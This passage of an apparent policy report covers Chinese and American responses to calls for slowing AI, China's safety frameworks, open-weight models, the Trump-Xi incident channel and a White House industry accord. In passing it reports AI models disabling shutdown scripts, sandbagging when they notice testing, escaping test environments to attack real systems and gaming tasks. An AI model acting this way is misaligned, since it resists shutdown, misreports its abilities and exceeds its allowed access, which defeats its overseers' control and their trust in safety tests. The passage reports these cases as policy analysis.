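Chinese commentators had their own interests, since the companies that would lose from tighter controls are Chinese. The state newspapers therefore had good reason to discuss Amodei's motives at greater length than the attack on Hugging Face, although knowing who would profit from a warning about agent swarms doesn't settle whether the swarms are dangerous.

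### Whether Amodei contradicted himself

Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, accused Amodei of contradicting himself. Xiang told the *Global Times* that Amodei accepted that worldwide pacing would require China's cooperation, but called for restrictions on chips, computing power and models and openly sought a larger American lead. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raised the same difficulty in KPBS's report. If Washington wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

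Amodei's four levels of agreement partly answer her question. A ban on AI assistance for biological weapons would protect China as much as the United States, regardless of who has more chips. The same is largely true of testing models before release. The difficulty begins with the speed limit on recursive self-improvement, because China would have to restrain the activity that might let it catch up.

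Amodei answered that a larger lead would leave room for both an American slowdown and negotiation, much as Anthropic had argued about safety talks in May. That answer leaves out what China would get in return. Amodei seemed aware of this problem, since he told CBS News on 13 September that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down.

Rivals can restrict each other's technology and still negotiate. Western governments limited exports of advanced technology to the Soviet Union throughout the SALT talks, which Amodei used as his model for the speed limit. But by then each superpower could destroy the other, and the talks capped forces that were roughly comparable. Amodei wanted the gap between the US and China to widen for three to five years before the hardest bargaining. His two requests are compatible, but together they make an unattractive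 offer to Beijing.

Sun Chenghao, a security researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lianhe Zaobao that each of Amodei's proposed restrictions could have a legitimate basis in security or intellectual property, but that they become competition policy if their success is judged by whether they delay China's progress. Protecting a model from theft easily passes this test, because a stolen model is dangerous in anyone's hands. The chip controls fail it, because Amodei wanted them specifically to slow China down. Amodei would answer that the delay gives time for safety work, but only the side that is ahead decides how to use that time.

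### What slowing down would have meant for China

Even without the restrictions, China had less reason than America to want a slowdown. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) explains that Chinese companies have less computing power and make slower progress, so they think rapid AI self-improvement is still a long way off. Policymakers in Beijing seem to agree. A slowdown would require them to give up growth now to avoid a crisis they do not expect soon, while their companies are trying to catch up with American models.

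In the simple model of the American lead, an equal slowdown leaves the gap unchanged for as long as the agreement lasts, so China would be agreeing to remain second. If American progress slowed to 50% of its old rate and export controls held Chinese progress to 40%, a seven-month gap would grow to 10.6 months in three years.

An American slowdown by itself would have had the opposite effect, giving Chinese developers a chance to catch up and Chinese chipmakers time to improve. A government interested only in winning might have praised Amodei's sense of responsibility and waited. Beijing attacked him instead, which suggests that it expected the restrictions but not the slowdown. That expectation was reasonable, since Washington already had the controls and had just issued the advisory, whereas no company had accepted a limit on its pace.

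Ma and others Qi interviewed saw no real difference between Amodei and the officials who opposed him, because both wanted to keep America ahead. They were right about the shared aim, but on chips, at least, Amodei's plan was worse for Beijing than the policy of President Trump, who rejected the plan. The Trump administration had been open to selling China the H200 chip, while Amodei wanted no powerful chips sold to China at all.

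China also had a position to protect in open-weight models. Roughly 70% of derivative models on Hugging Face (those adapted from an existing model) now start from a Chinese one, according to the Trivium China Podcast, whose introduction describes the pursuit of open-weight models as a geopolitical position for China. Rules designed around a few closed American laboratories could threaten that influence, for instance by requiring a developer to repeat tests whenever someone modifies its model. Amodei had not proposed such a requirement, but Chinese developers would have little say in a standard drawn up by their competitors.

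According to Schaefer, China refused because, although it takes AI risk seriously, it won't accept that its own progress is the problem. Sun likewise thought that the two countries disagreed less about the need for safety than about how it relates to development and who defines the rules. He recommended starting with limited, verifiable risks that neither side wants. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing on 15 September that the two countries should "go ahead and build up" their dialogue on AI. On 23 September, the day before Trump and Xi were due to meet, the state press was still arguing against a slowdown, but in milder terms. China Daily's *AI needs a steering wheel more than it needs brakes* (2026) called the American executives' appeal a rare display of unity and said the question was how to develop and govern AI effectively, not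 whether to do so.

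## Whether China takes AI safety seriously

Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to Amodei's essay by warning about fearmongering. A day later, on 15 September, he sounded much closer to Amodei, urging countries to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent [AI] from getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). The two statements are compatible, because a government can fear a danger and still reject a foreign company's proposal for dealing with it.

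Chinese officials have recognised repeatedly, and in some detail, that AI could cause a catastrophe. They have begun to act on that belief, although they wrote most of their binding rules for other purposes. They have shown almost no willingness to slow development because of it.

### What *anquan* means

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. In English, AI safety usually refers to accidents and misbehaving models, and security to attackers and foreign threats. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), Channing Lee argues that using one word for both blurs the boundaries between frontier risk, public safety and regime security. Lee works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American organisation that studies technological rivalry.

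Official documents about AI *anquan* therefore cover a wide range of risks. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's national committee on cybersecurity standards, TC260, lists as a risk countries that use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. By this definition, Amodei's chip restrictions are a threat to AI safety. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) found that an earlier set of safety standards encoded the Party's existing practices of information control. It called key aspects of the official view "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies".

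The word "control" is just as ambiguous. Xi Jinping has called for human control over AI, and Lee asks whose control he means. How often Chinese officials mention AI safety is therefore weak evidence that they take it seriously. The specific dangers they name are better evidence, especially dangers unrelated to censorship, such as models that deceive their testers or resist shutdown.

### The framework of 14 September

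TC260 released the third edition of its framework at the opening of National Cybersecurity Week. Research institutes and companies helped draft it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the Party's internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

The drafters have gone further on loss of control with each edition. In 2024 they wrote that future AI might obtain resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. In 2025 they added that AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence, and they adopted the prevention of loss of control as a principle. In 2026 they wrote that AI was already showing a tendency towards recursive self-improvement, and called for "attention and vigilance", in The Straits Times' translation, in case the technology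 outran human foresight and control. This warning is very close to Amodei's first reason for slowing down.

TC260 also reported that some models had already altered or disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, and that some had deliberately done badly when they noticed they were being tested. Others had broken out of isolation and into real outside systems to improve their scores, which matches the July attack on Hugging Face. The committee concluded that such behaviour makes it harder to control and interrupt models and to trust safety tests. It called for research into agreed rules for catastrophic AI risks, and listed threats to human survival among the risks that demand prompt action.

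The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes Gabriel Wagner, who writes about Chinese policy for the research group Concordia AI, as seeing "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government. He is right when it comes to their views on the dangers themselves.

The framework is weaker evidence of action. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, points out that it is guidance, not law. The drafters also called promoting innovation and development the "first priority", and some of their remedies have been thin. In the 2025 edition they accepted that criminals could use open-source models to train malicious ones, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that they proposed only to strengthen assessment of how security flaws spread. The new edition goes beyond listing dangers in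 the case of agents, with an appendix of about nine pages on managing their risks.

Xi has used language similar to that of the standards committee, which doesn't speak for the leadership. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, he said that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. His speech contained his first known reference to loss of control as a risk specific to AI, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments. The same commentary found it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment as safety researchers understand it. Xi may have meant several kinds of loss of control, including political ones.

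Officials also disagree, or did until recently, about how urgent the danger is. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a state think tank that tests models and helps set standards. One of its reports discussed models that resist alignment but ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. In February 2026, CAICT added tests for deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, according to *AI Safety in China #26*.

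### Chen Yixin's essay

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, raised different worries in an essay published in a CAC magazine on 13 September, the day after Amodei's appeared. The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* found no sign that the timing was coordinated. Chen did not mention the calls for a slowdown.

He described six kinds of risk. The first was the political risk that "hostile forces" could use AI to produce rumours, deepfakes and automated accounts that would turn people against each other and against the system. Lee adds that he feared a convincing fabrication about a senior leader could cause unrest. The other five were cyberattacks, espionage and data leaks, foreign technology controls and monopolies, the use of algorithms in governing society, and military AI.

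Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, although Martin notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using them against China. Chen feared that some countries could now find security flaws quickly and in large numbers, then link them into complete attacks on critical infrastructure. Bessent had a similar worry about the Federal Reserve's payment systems.

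The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column, stresses that Chen did not mention human extinction. This sets him apart from Amodei, but it is limited evidence of the Chinese government's overall view, because Chen runs an intelligence service and wrote mainly about the threats his ministry exists to counter. A day later, a committee under a different Party body published its warning about recursive self-improvement.

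Chen also left out China's own conduct. Martin mentions leaked documents that appeared to show a state-backed platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure. A minister who warns about AI-assisted hacking may fear falling behind in it, and that fear gives him no reason to want slower development at home. Lee found that the essay proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter governance of data and online information, better monitoring of risks and more home-grown technology. In the essay's opening, which Cowhig (2026) translated into English, Chen called innovation the primary driving force and security the baseline requirement.

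### Registration and testing before release

China's most substantial binding rules apply before a model reaches the public. Kyle Chan explains that developers must register most new public-facing models with the government and pass a series of tests. Other rules require labels on AI-generated content and limit how humanlike chatbots can be.

Chan thinks these rules are generally aimed at political and social risks. Officials don't want a chatbot to give the wrong answer about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, make users psychologically dependent, endanger children, or help start a mass movement against the Party. Some of these aims would be familiar to a Western regulator, and others are censorship. Very few concern loss of control, and a model that passes every political test could still help someone build a weapon.

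The system still matters for catastrophic risk, because a government that already tests models before release can add new tests. Beijing has also shown that it will hold companies back. In 2023, Chinese developers delayed their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules for generative AI, and released several major products after the rules took effect in August. Beijing accepted the delay for the sake of control over content, even though it set back companies that were trying to catch up with ChatGPT. The delay applied to products and did not extend to research.

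Regulators have since turned to AI agents. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry identified "operational loss of control" as a risk. They required developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, according to CNA, and wanted users to keep the final say over decisions. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, urged particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. China is also drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, says it would be the first in the world.

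These steps are the best evidence that Beijing acts on the danger Amodei described. But a requirement to "improve" an ability is vague, and much depends on what the national standard will require. Neither registration nor an American pre-release review would have caught the July attack. Beijing relies on obligations for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. It has not proposed embedded evaluators, who could see a company's internal tests.

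The China AI Safety and Development Association is China's counterpart to the British and American testing institutes. In June 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that when the association began work that February, it mainly represented the country in international discussions. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes two measures from autumn 2025. A revision of the cybersecurity law created no new duties for AI developers, and guidelines for grading and responding to AI incidents did not explicitly address frontier risks.

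### What Chinese laboratories do

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has come closest to describing when development should stop. It follows what it calls the AI-45° Law, which holds that capability and safety should rise together, like a 45-degree line on a graph. In a technical report of July 2025, it defined "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as thresholds beyond which risk is intolerable. It said that if a model crosses a red line, its developer should suspend development, deployment or both. The laboratory tested models for dangers such as hacking, help with biological weapons, deception and self-replication, and found that some crossed yellow lines but none crossed a red line.

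Following the AI-45° Law strictly would mean slowing down whenever safety research fell behind, which is what Amodei asked companies to do. So a state-backed Chinese laboratory has written a version of the pacing idea, but it can't impose its lines on DeepSeek or Moonshot. Lee thinks Chinese researchers working on frontier risks have far less authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies.

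Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments when they first appeared at the 2024 Seoul summit. Other Chinese firms later joined a domestic pledge coordinated by the AI Industry Alliance of China. Critics can quote such pledges when a company falls short, but signing one requires little of a company.

DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. If the report is accurate, the company's managers at least consider the dangers worth measuring. Outsiders can't tell how good the tests are, what the results were, or whether a bad result would delay a release.

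The available outside tests have found safety problems. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. CAICT found that most of the coding models it tested lacked safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. In August, Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute. American models had done the same kind of thing that summer, so the incident shows that Chinese developers share the problem, but not that they are unusually careless.

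Some developers seem to be doing more. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in September, a new safety department at ByteDance, and work at DeepSeek to stop agents gaming their tasks. In October it reported that Moonshot was curbing Kimi's use for offensive hacking. According to Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, and Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie have begun to speak publicly about safety evaluation and artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental tasks).

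Chinese developers have more reason to worry about censorship than about a rogue model. Lee explains that politically sensitive output can endanger a company's future, whereas catastrophic risks seem distant. Regulators set these priorities, and they could change them by penalizing companies as heavily for failing a test for deception or bioweapons as for giving a forbidden answer about Tiananmen.

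### Adoption targets and military plans

Beijing's economic policy, however, strongly promotes AI adoption. Under the "AI+" initiative of 2025, the government wants adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The initiative covers science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and foreign cooperation. Local governments offer AI companies funding and cheaper rent, and more than 500 million people in China had used AI applications by mid-2026, according to Cowhig.

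These targets are weaker evidence against Chinese restraint than they look, because a country could in principle spread existing models through its factories and hospitals and still limit work at the frontier. But wide adoption gives a misbehaving AI agent more systems to damage, and gives officials and companies a reason to resist any rule that might delay the next model. Lee observes that local officials have their own incentives to build computing centres and show high adoption.

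Military policy shows even less sign of restraint. The armed forces' doctrine has included "intelligentization", the use of AI throughout warfare, for more than a decade, and a 2019 defence white paper made it a formal objective. Lee finds little evidence in published doctrine that anyone in the military wants to hold back. At the United Nations in September, a Chinese diplomat urged governments to approach military AI cautiously and avoid an arms race. China has accepted at least one narrow limit on military AI. In 2024, Xi agreed with President Joe Biden that humans must control decisions to fire nuclear weapons.

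### How analysts explain the record

Lee argues that Chinese officials weigh speed against control, rather than against safety as Americans do. The Ministry of State Security and the CAC worry that AI could weaken the Party's command of information and social order, while the planning and industry ministries want rapid adoption. This explains Chen's essay and the political content of the tests well, but it is a weaker explanation of the September framework, in which a committee under the CAC wrote at length about models that deceive testers and escape. Lee accepts that the camps overlap. The security bureaucracy may be starting to see rogue agents as another thing outside the Party's control.

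Chan attributes China's relative calm to a belief among its developers and policymakers that rapid AI self-improvement is still far off. That belief rests partly on a shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's Liang told investors in May that China had 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, Tse has similarly described the Chinese AI community as less interested in self-improvement than in practical applications.

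But a takeoff in California could also harm China. Agents that escape from an American company could attack Chinese networks, and Chan reports that Beijing has watched the American incidents closely. He sees limited signs that it is beginning to take cyberattacks and runaway AI more seriously. If he is right about why Beijing is calm, Chinese policy will probably change as Chinese laboratories get closer to automating their own research. The September framework may be an early sign, since its drafters described recursive self-improvement as a present tendency.

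Tse told CNA that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" and differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised". The agreement is plausible, since an American safety researcher could have written much of the framework. But the difference in priorities is larger than Tse's wording suggests, because priorities decide which tests a government makes compulsory. Two governments with the same list of dangers can end up with very different rules if one ranks deepfakes first and the other ranks rogue agents first.

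Kendra Schaefer of Trivium thinks China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept its own progress as the problem. On the Trivium China Podcast, she argues that Beijing's reply to Amodei looked more dismissive than it was, given how much AI regulation China is already planning. The draft standard for agents supports her view, as does a Chinese diplomat's statement in August that the country was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. Her view also explains how Guo could reject Amodei's proposal on Monday and call for stronger safeguards on Tuesday.

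One weakness of the position she describes is that, if dangerous behaviour comes with greater capability, Chinese progress brings the danger closer just as American progress does. Kimi K3's behaviour in the British test suggests that this has already happened. Beijing can reasonably object to a plan that would hold back only China, but that doesn't justify exempting Chinese models from concerns that its own standards committee has put in writing.

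Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations doubts that Beijing's concern about AI safety will lead it to accept strong international commitments or keep them, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*. Other sceptics point to the talks held under Biden. Hart, an analyst quoted in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), said that Beijing had used them mainly to learn about the United States and often sent diplomats without technical expertise. Critics cited in ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* expect Beijing to use any new talks as a cover for complaints about export controls. *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* replies that AI has advanced so much since the Biden-era talks that Beijing now pays more attention to the risks.

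China's domestic record can't settle McGuire's doubt about international promises, because a government may restrain its own companies for its own reasons and still refuse to let foreigners check. The sceptics have one strong point, which is that nobody has identified a case in which Beijing held back a Chinese model because it might escape human control. Until someone does, the most cautious summary may be that of Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who said in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda but that officials had not made up their minds about it.

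### Why open weights are the hard case

Open-weight models force Beijing to choose between aims it can usually pursue together. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and neither the developer nor the regulator can see where the copies go. TC260 acknowledged in September that people can remove or weaken open models' safety mechanisms and that developers can't repair every copy. It also criticised closed models because outsiders can't easily audit them.

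Moonshot uploaded the full weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule and six days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. By the time the British institute found in August that the model could get around its test restrictions, anyone could have downloaded a copy. A laboratory that discovers such a flaw in a closed model can restrict access to it, but Moonshot could only try to avoid the flaw in later models.

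Beijing has strong reasons to accept this risk, because open weights make China more secure in the broad sense of *anquan*. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) describe open weights as a response to the shortage of computing power. Developers around the world improve Chinese models for free, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to them. Poorer countries that build on the models may also adopt Chinese technical standards. Government offices, banks and the armed forces can run an open model offline on secret data, without a foreign supplier that could cut them off.

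They can help defenders too. Hugging Face investigated the July attack with GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful.

The Chinese government tolerates models that anyone can modify, despite its worries about political control. Graham Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, doubts that dissidents' use of open models would change this policy. Reaching many people in China means using platforms that verify identities and monitor posts. The best models can also need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, and developers build some political discipline into the weights. Beijing can therefore control what its citizens read without controlling every copy of a model. Webster thinks a growing threat of cyberattacks on Chinese interests is more likely to prompt a crackdown, though it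 evidently had not done so by August.

An engineer at Zhipu made a related argument to Cheung and Wang: few people have enough computing power to threaten China's security with an open model, and the one country that does, the United States, already has better models. That may be true of large cyberattacks, but it is much less convincing for biological weapons, where a small group might need only one copy of the model and good advice.

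Some Chinese scholars want limits for this reason. Huang Li proposes a list of models that developers may not publish, including any whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. At a roundtable that China's supreme court held in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers. Developers would only have to file ordinary open models with the regulator, while frontier models would need a security assessment and come under export controls. Core technology affecting national security would, in principle, stay closed. By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining this kind of system to ordinary readers.

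The government has moved in that direction, partly for commercial reasons. Commerce ministry officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models, and raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence. That would protect Chinese technology from foreigners, which is a separate aim from AI safety. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, the standards body has also begun drafting rules for how developers release and reuse open models. Concordia AI judged that the new AI export controls China introduced in October were "not the end of open weight".

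Schaefer thinks only a major security incident could reverse Beijing's calculation. She expects Beijing would then close itself off, as it did over COVID-19, rather than share what had happened. An incident might therefore produce the restraint Amodei wanted without the cooperation. Chinese laboratories would stop publishing their best models, though people would keep using the copies they had already downloaded. Foreign researchers would learn little about what had gone wrong.

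Her forecast rests on one precedent, and an AI incident might leave more evidence abroad than the start of an epidemic did. If an open model caused it, researchers everywhere could study its weights. But if it happened inside a Chinese laboratory, outsiders would depend on what Beijing chose to tell them. That is a good reason to agree in advance on what each country must report.

### China and the United States by the same standard

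According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, many Chinese experts think China already has a fairly comprehensive AI governance system and the United States lacks even a basic federal one. Some ask why Washington presents itself as the leader on AI safety. The table compares the two countries on the same questions as of autumn 2026.

| Question | China | United States |
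|---|---|---|
| Do national leaders acknowledge loss of control? | Xi did in July | Trump called an AI takeover a hoax; Bessent counted uncontrolled agents among the major risks |
| Must developers pass a government test before release? | Yes, for most public-facing models, mainly on political and social content | No federal law requires it, and the testing framework is formally voluntary |
| Has the government held back a release? | Yes, chatbots for months in 2023, while it wrote rules on generative AI | Yes, two Anthropic models for 19 days in 2026, over hacking |
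| Can independent evaluators see unreleased models? | Beijing has not proposed it | At Anthropic, by a contract with METR; no law requires it |
| What do developers publish about dangerous behaviour? | Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes test results; DeepSeek reportedly keeps its own private | OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of their own incidents |
| Has the government accepted a limit on the pace of development? | No | No |

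If the Chinese framework can be dismissed because it is only guidance, so can the American testing framework, which is voluntary and which the White House has kept secret. Beijing's "AI+" targets are no more evidence that it doesn't take safety seriously than Trump's promise never to "stifle the growth" of AI is evidence that Washington doesn't. The American government deserves credit for the only case in which either country took a leading model off the market because of what it could do rather than what it might say.

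The Chinese state has more rules and a more consistent official position on the danger than the American government, while American companies have disclosed much more than Chinese ones about how their models misbehave. Which country appears more serious therefore depends on whether one compares Xi with Trump or DeepSeek with Anthropic. The American disclosures matter in China too, because Chinese regulators' warnings about escaping agents draw on incidents that American companies reported.

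The silence of Chinese developers is also hard to interpret. Yaqiu Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, argues that debate about AI in China is quiet because it is controlled, not because people agree. Chinese researchers who shared the fears of Jacob Coxon or the signatories of the American employees' letter would take a much greater risk than they did by saying so. The lack of similar protests in China is therefore poor evidence that nobody there shares their fears.

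The two systems might also respond differently to a disaster. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia argued that central authority over infrastructure and business could help China react faster, The News International reports. Beijing could probably order a data centre to shut down without waiting for a court. But a company that fears punishment may hide a problem from the officials who could stop it. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment thought neither government appeared prepared for a real loss of control.

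## What the two governments agreed in late September 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington on 24 and 25 September, less than two weeks after both governments dismissed Amodei's essay. They agreed to hold talks on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six American companies signed a separate accord on the companies' internal safety checks. Neither agreement limits how fast AI develops.

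### The summit

Trump had ruled out a slowdown before the talks began. In a speech to the United Nations on 22 September, he compared worries about AI safety to climate change and other supposed hoaxes, and said that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI (Prescott 2026, *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*).

Trump then wrote on social media that super intelligence, his preferred name for AI, would be a big topic at the summit, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He said China held the same position. Prescott places the post after the leaders' meetings, while Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), an AFP report, places it before them. The earlier timing is more likely because Trump wrote about the discussion in the future tense.

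At the White House on Thursday 24 September, Xi said the two countries had "the capability and responsibility" to manage AI for good and keep its development "always under human control". In the remarks AFP quoted, he did not adopt Trump's position or ask for slower development.

Trump later told reporters that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because the United States was so far ahead, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. That is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that China wanted to leave AI exactly where it was. Xi may have suggested some kind of limit in private, but neither government mentioned one when it announced the results.

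### The two accounts of the results

The two governments published separate accounts within a day of each other. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), whose main points appear in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). In substance, both describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral communication channel for incidents.

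The two governments' announcements differ on what to call the technology. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and wrote that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence". The Chinese ministry announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents", and listed no agreement on terminology among its eight results. Al Bayan quotes a Chinese spokesperson as saying that China respected the American wording and that the two sides could keep discussing the matter and seek consensus. This seems to be a polite response that doesn't commit China to using the American term.

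The two accounts also differ slightly on when the next exchange would take place. The White House wrote "by November 2026", and the ministry wrote "in November 2026".

The White House had presented something as agreed that Beijing did not confirm. The name itself matters little, but the discrepancy is a good reason to rely mainly on the points that appear in both accounts.

### The incident channel

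Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed the channel to Vice-Premier He Lifeng on 20 September, during their talks before the summit. UDN's *川習會前美拋AI通報機制* summarises a Politico report in which four people familiar with the plan described it as a direct line for the two men to use if an AI incident affected national security. One of the four said it was basically Bessent and He, not a formal body of experts, and another dismissed the official description as nonsense. Bessent told CNBC that the important thing was to start talking, and that the dialogue would meet in Shenzhen in about two months.

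When Politico published its report on 22 September, China had not publicly accepted the channel. On 30 September, Prescott still questioned whether it had, but the Chinese ministry had announced its agreement four days earlier. His complaint that the leaders' meeting had added no details was better founded. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other.

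That same week, according to Prescott, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one broke out of its test environment and took unauthorised actions on the internet. Other OpenAI agents had behaved unexpectedly on American government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. It is unclear from the two accounts whether Bessent should have told He about either case.

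A sensible threshold would be hard to set. Prescott cites a report that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, far too many for two senior officials to discuss. If Washington reported only disasters, its warning might come too late to help. If it reported every escape from a test environment, it would reveal weaknesses in American systems to its main rival, and Beijing would have the same worry about Chinese systems. Officials also can't share incidents they don't know about, and neither government announced that companies would have to report incidents to it.

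Even an informal line could help in an emergency. If agents from an American company attacked a Chinese power grid, Beijing would urgently need to know whether Washington had ordered the attack, and He could ask Bessent without waiting for a committee of experts. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the new working groups because the groups could keep disputes from escalating. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that there is no formal AI agreement, and argue that the two governments need to make a habit of talking.

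The channel also resembles sharing evidence about incidents with Beijing, a measure Aditya Sinha thought Amodei had neglected. But Sinha wanted evidence that would change how Chinese officials judged their own risks, and a brief warning during a crisis is unlikely to do that. The dialogue is better suited to sharing such evidence. In November, Bessent said he expected it to include exchanges on how to test advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Amodei's second level of agreement with China also concerns such testing, although governments can compare methods without promising to test anything.

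### The White House accord

On Tuesday 29 September, Trump gathered the leaders of the American AI industry at the White House. He also signed an executive order that day directing the government to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. The document he and the companies signed is therefore called the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", but *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that the accord concerns AI in general.

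The six companies' signatories were Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Elon Musk for SpaceXAI (listed as xAI in most reports) and Greg Brockman, the company's president, for OpenAI. Sam Altman was giving the main speech at OpenAI's developer conference that day, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Two weeks after mocking Amodei as a "perfect little angel", Trump took questions from the press with him outside the West Wing.

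The accord fits on one page and describes four layers of control. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of it.

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats. It also makes sure that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
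2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent "external auditor or evaluator" makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They added that, as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

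The first layer goes beyond the pre-release testing in Trump's June order by also covering training. Its wording about hacking describes almost exactly what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July. Trump had called an AI takeover a hoax, so this was a notable concession that companies need to watch for models that misbehave on their own.

An internal safety team can find a danger and still lose the argument with executives who want to release a product. According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models broke into other organisations' systems. Executives can't so easily ignore a team that can go directly to the board committee. This helps only if the directors are willing to overrule the chief executive, and the companies choose their own directors.

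### What the accord leaves out

The accord creates no legal obligation, though Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also describes it as voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. Two companies could therefore hire different auditors, run different tests and both report success, and nobody could compare the results.

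Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* collects further objections. Luiza Jarovsky, who studies AI governance, pointed out that the accord doesn't define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" and offers no way to measure them. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, called it "deeply unimpressive" because the companies can define safety for themselves and face no stated consequences for a breach. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of the industry, noted that the accord omits pacing, although several of the signatories had endorsed it about two weeks earlier.

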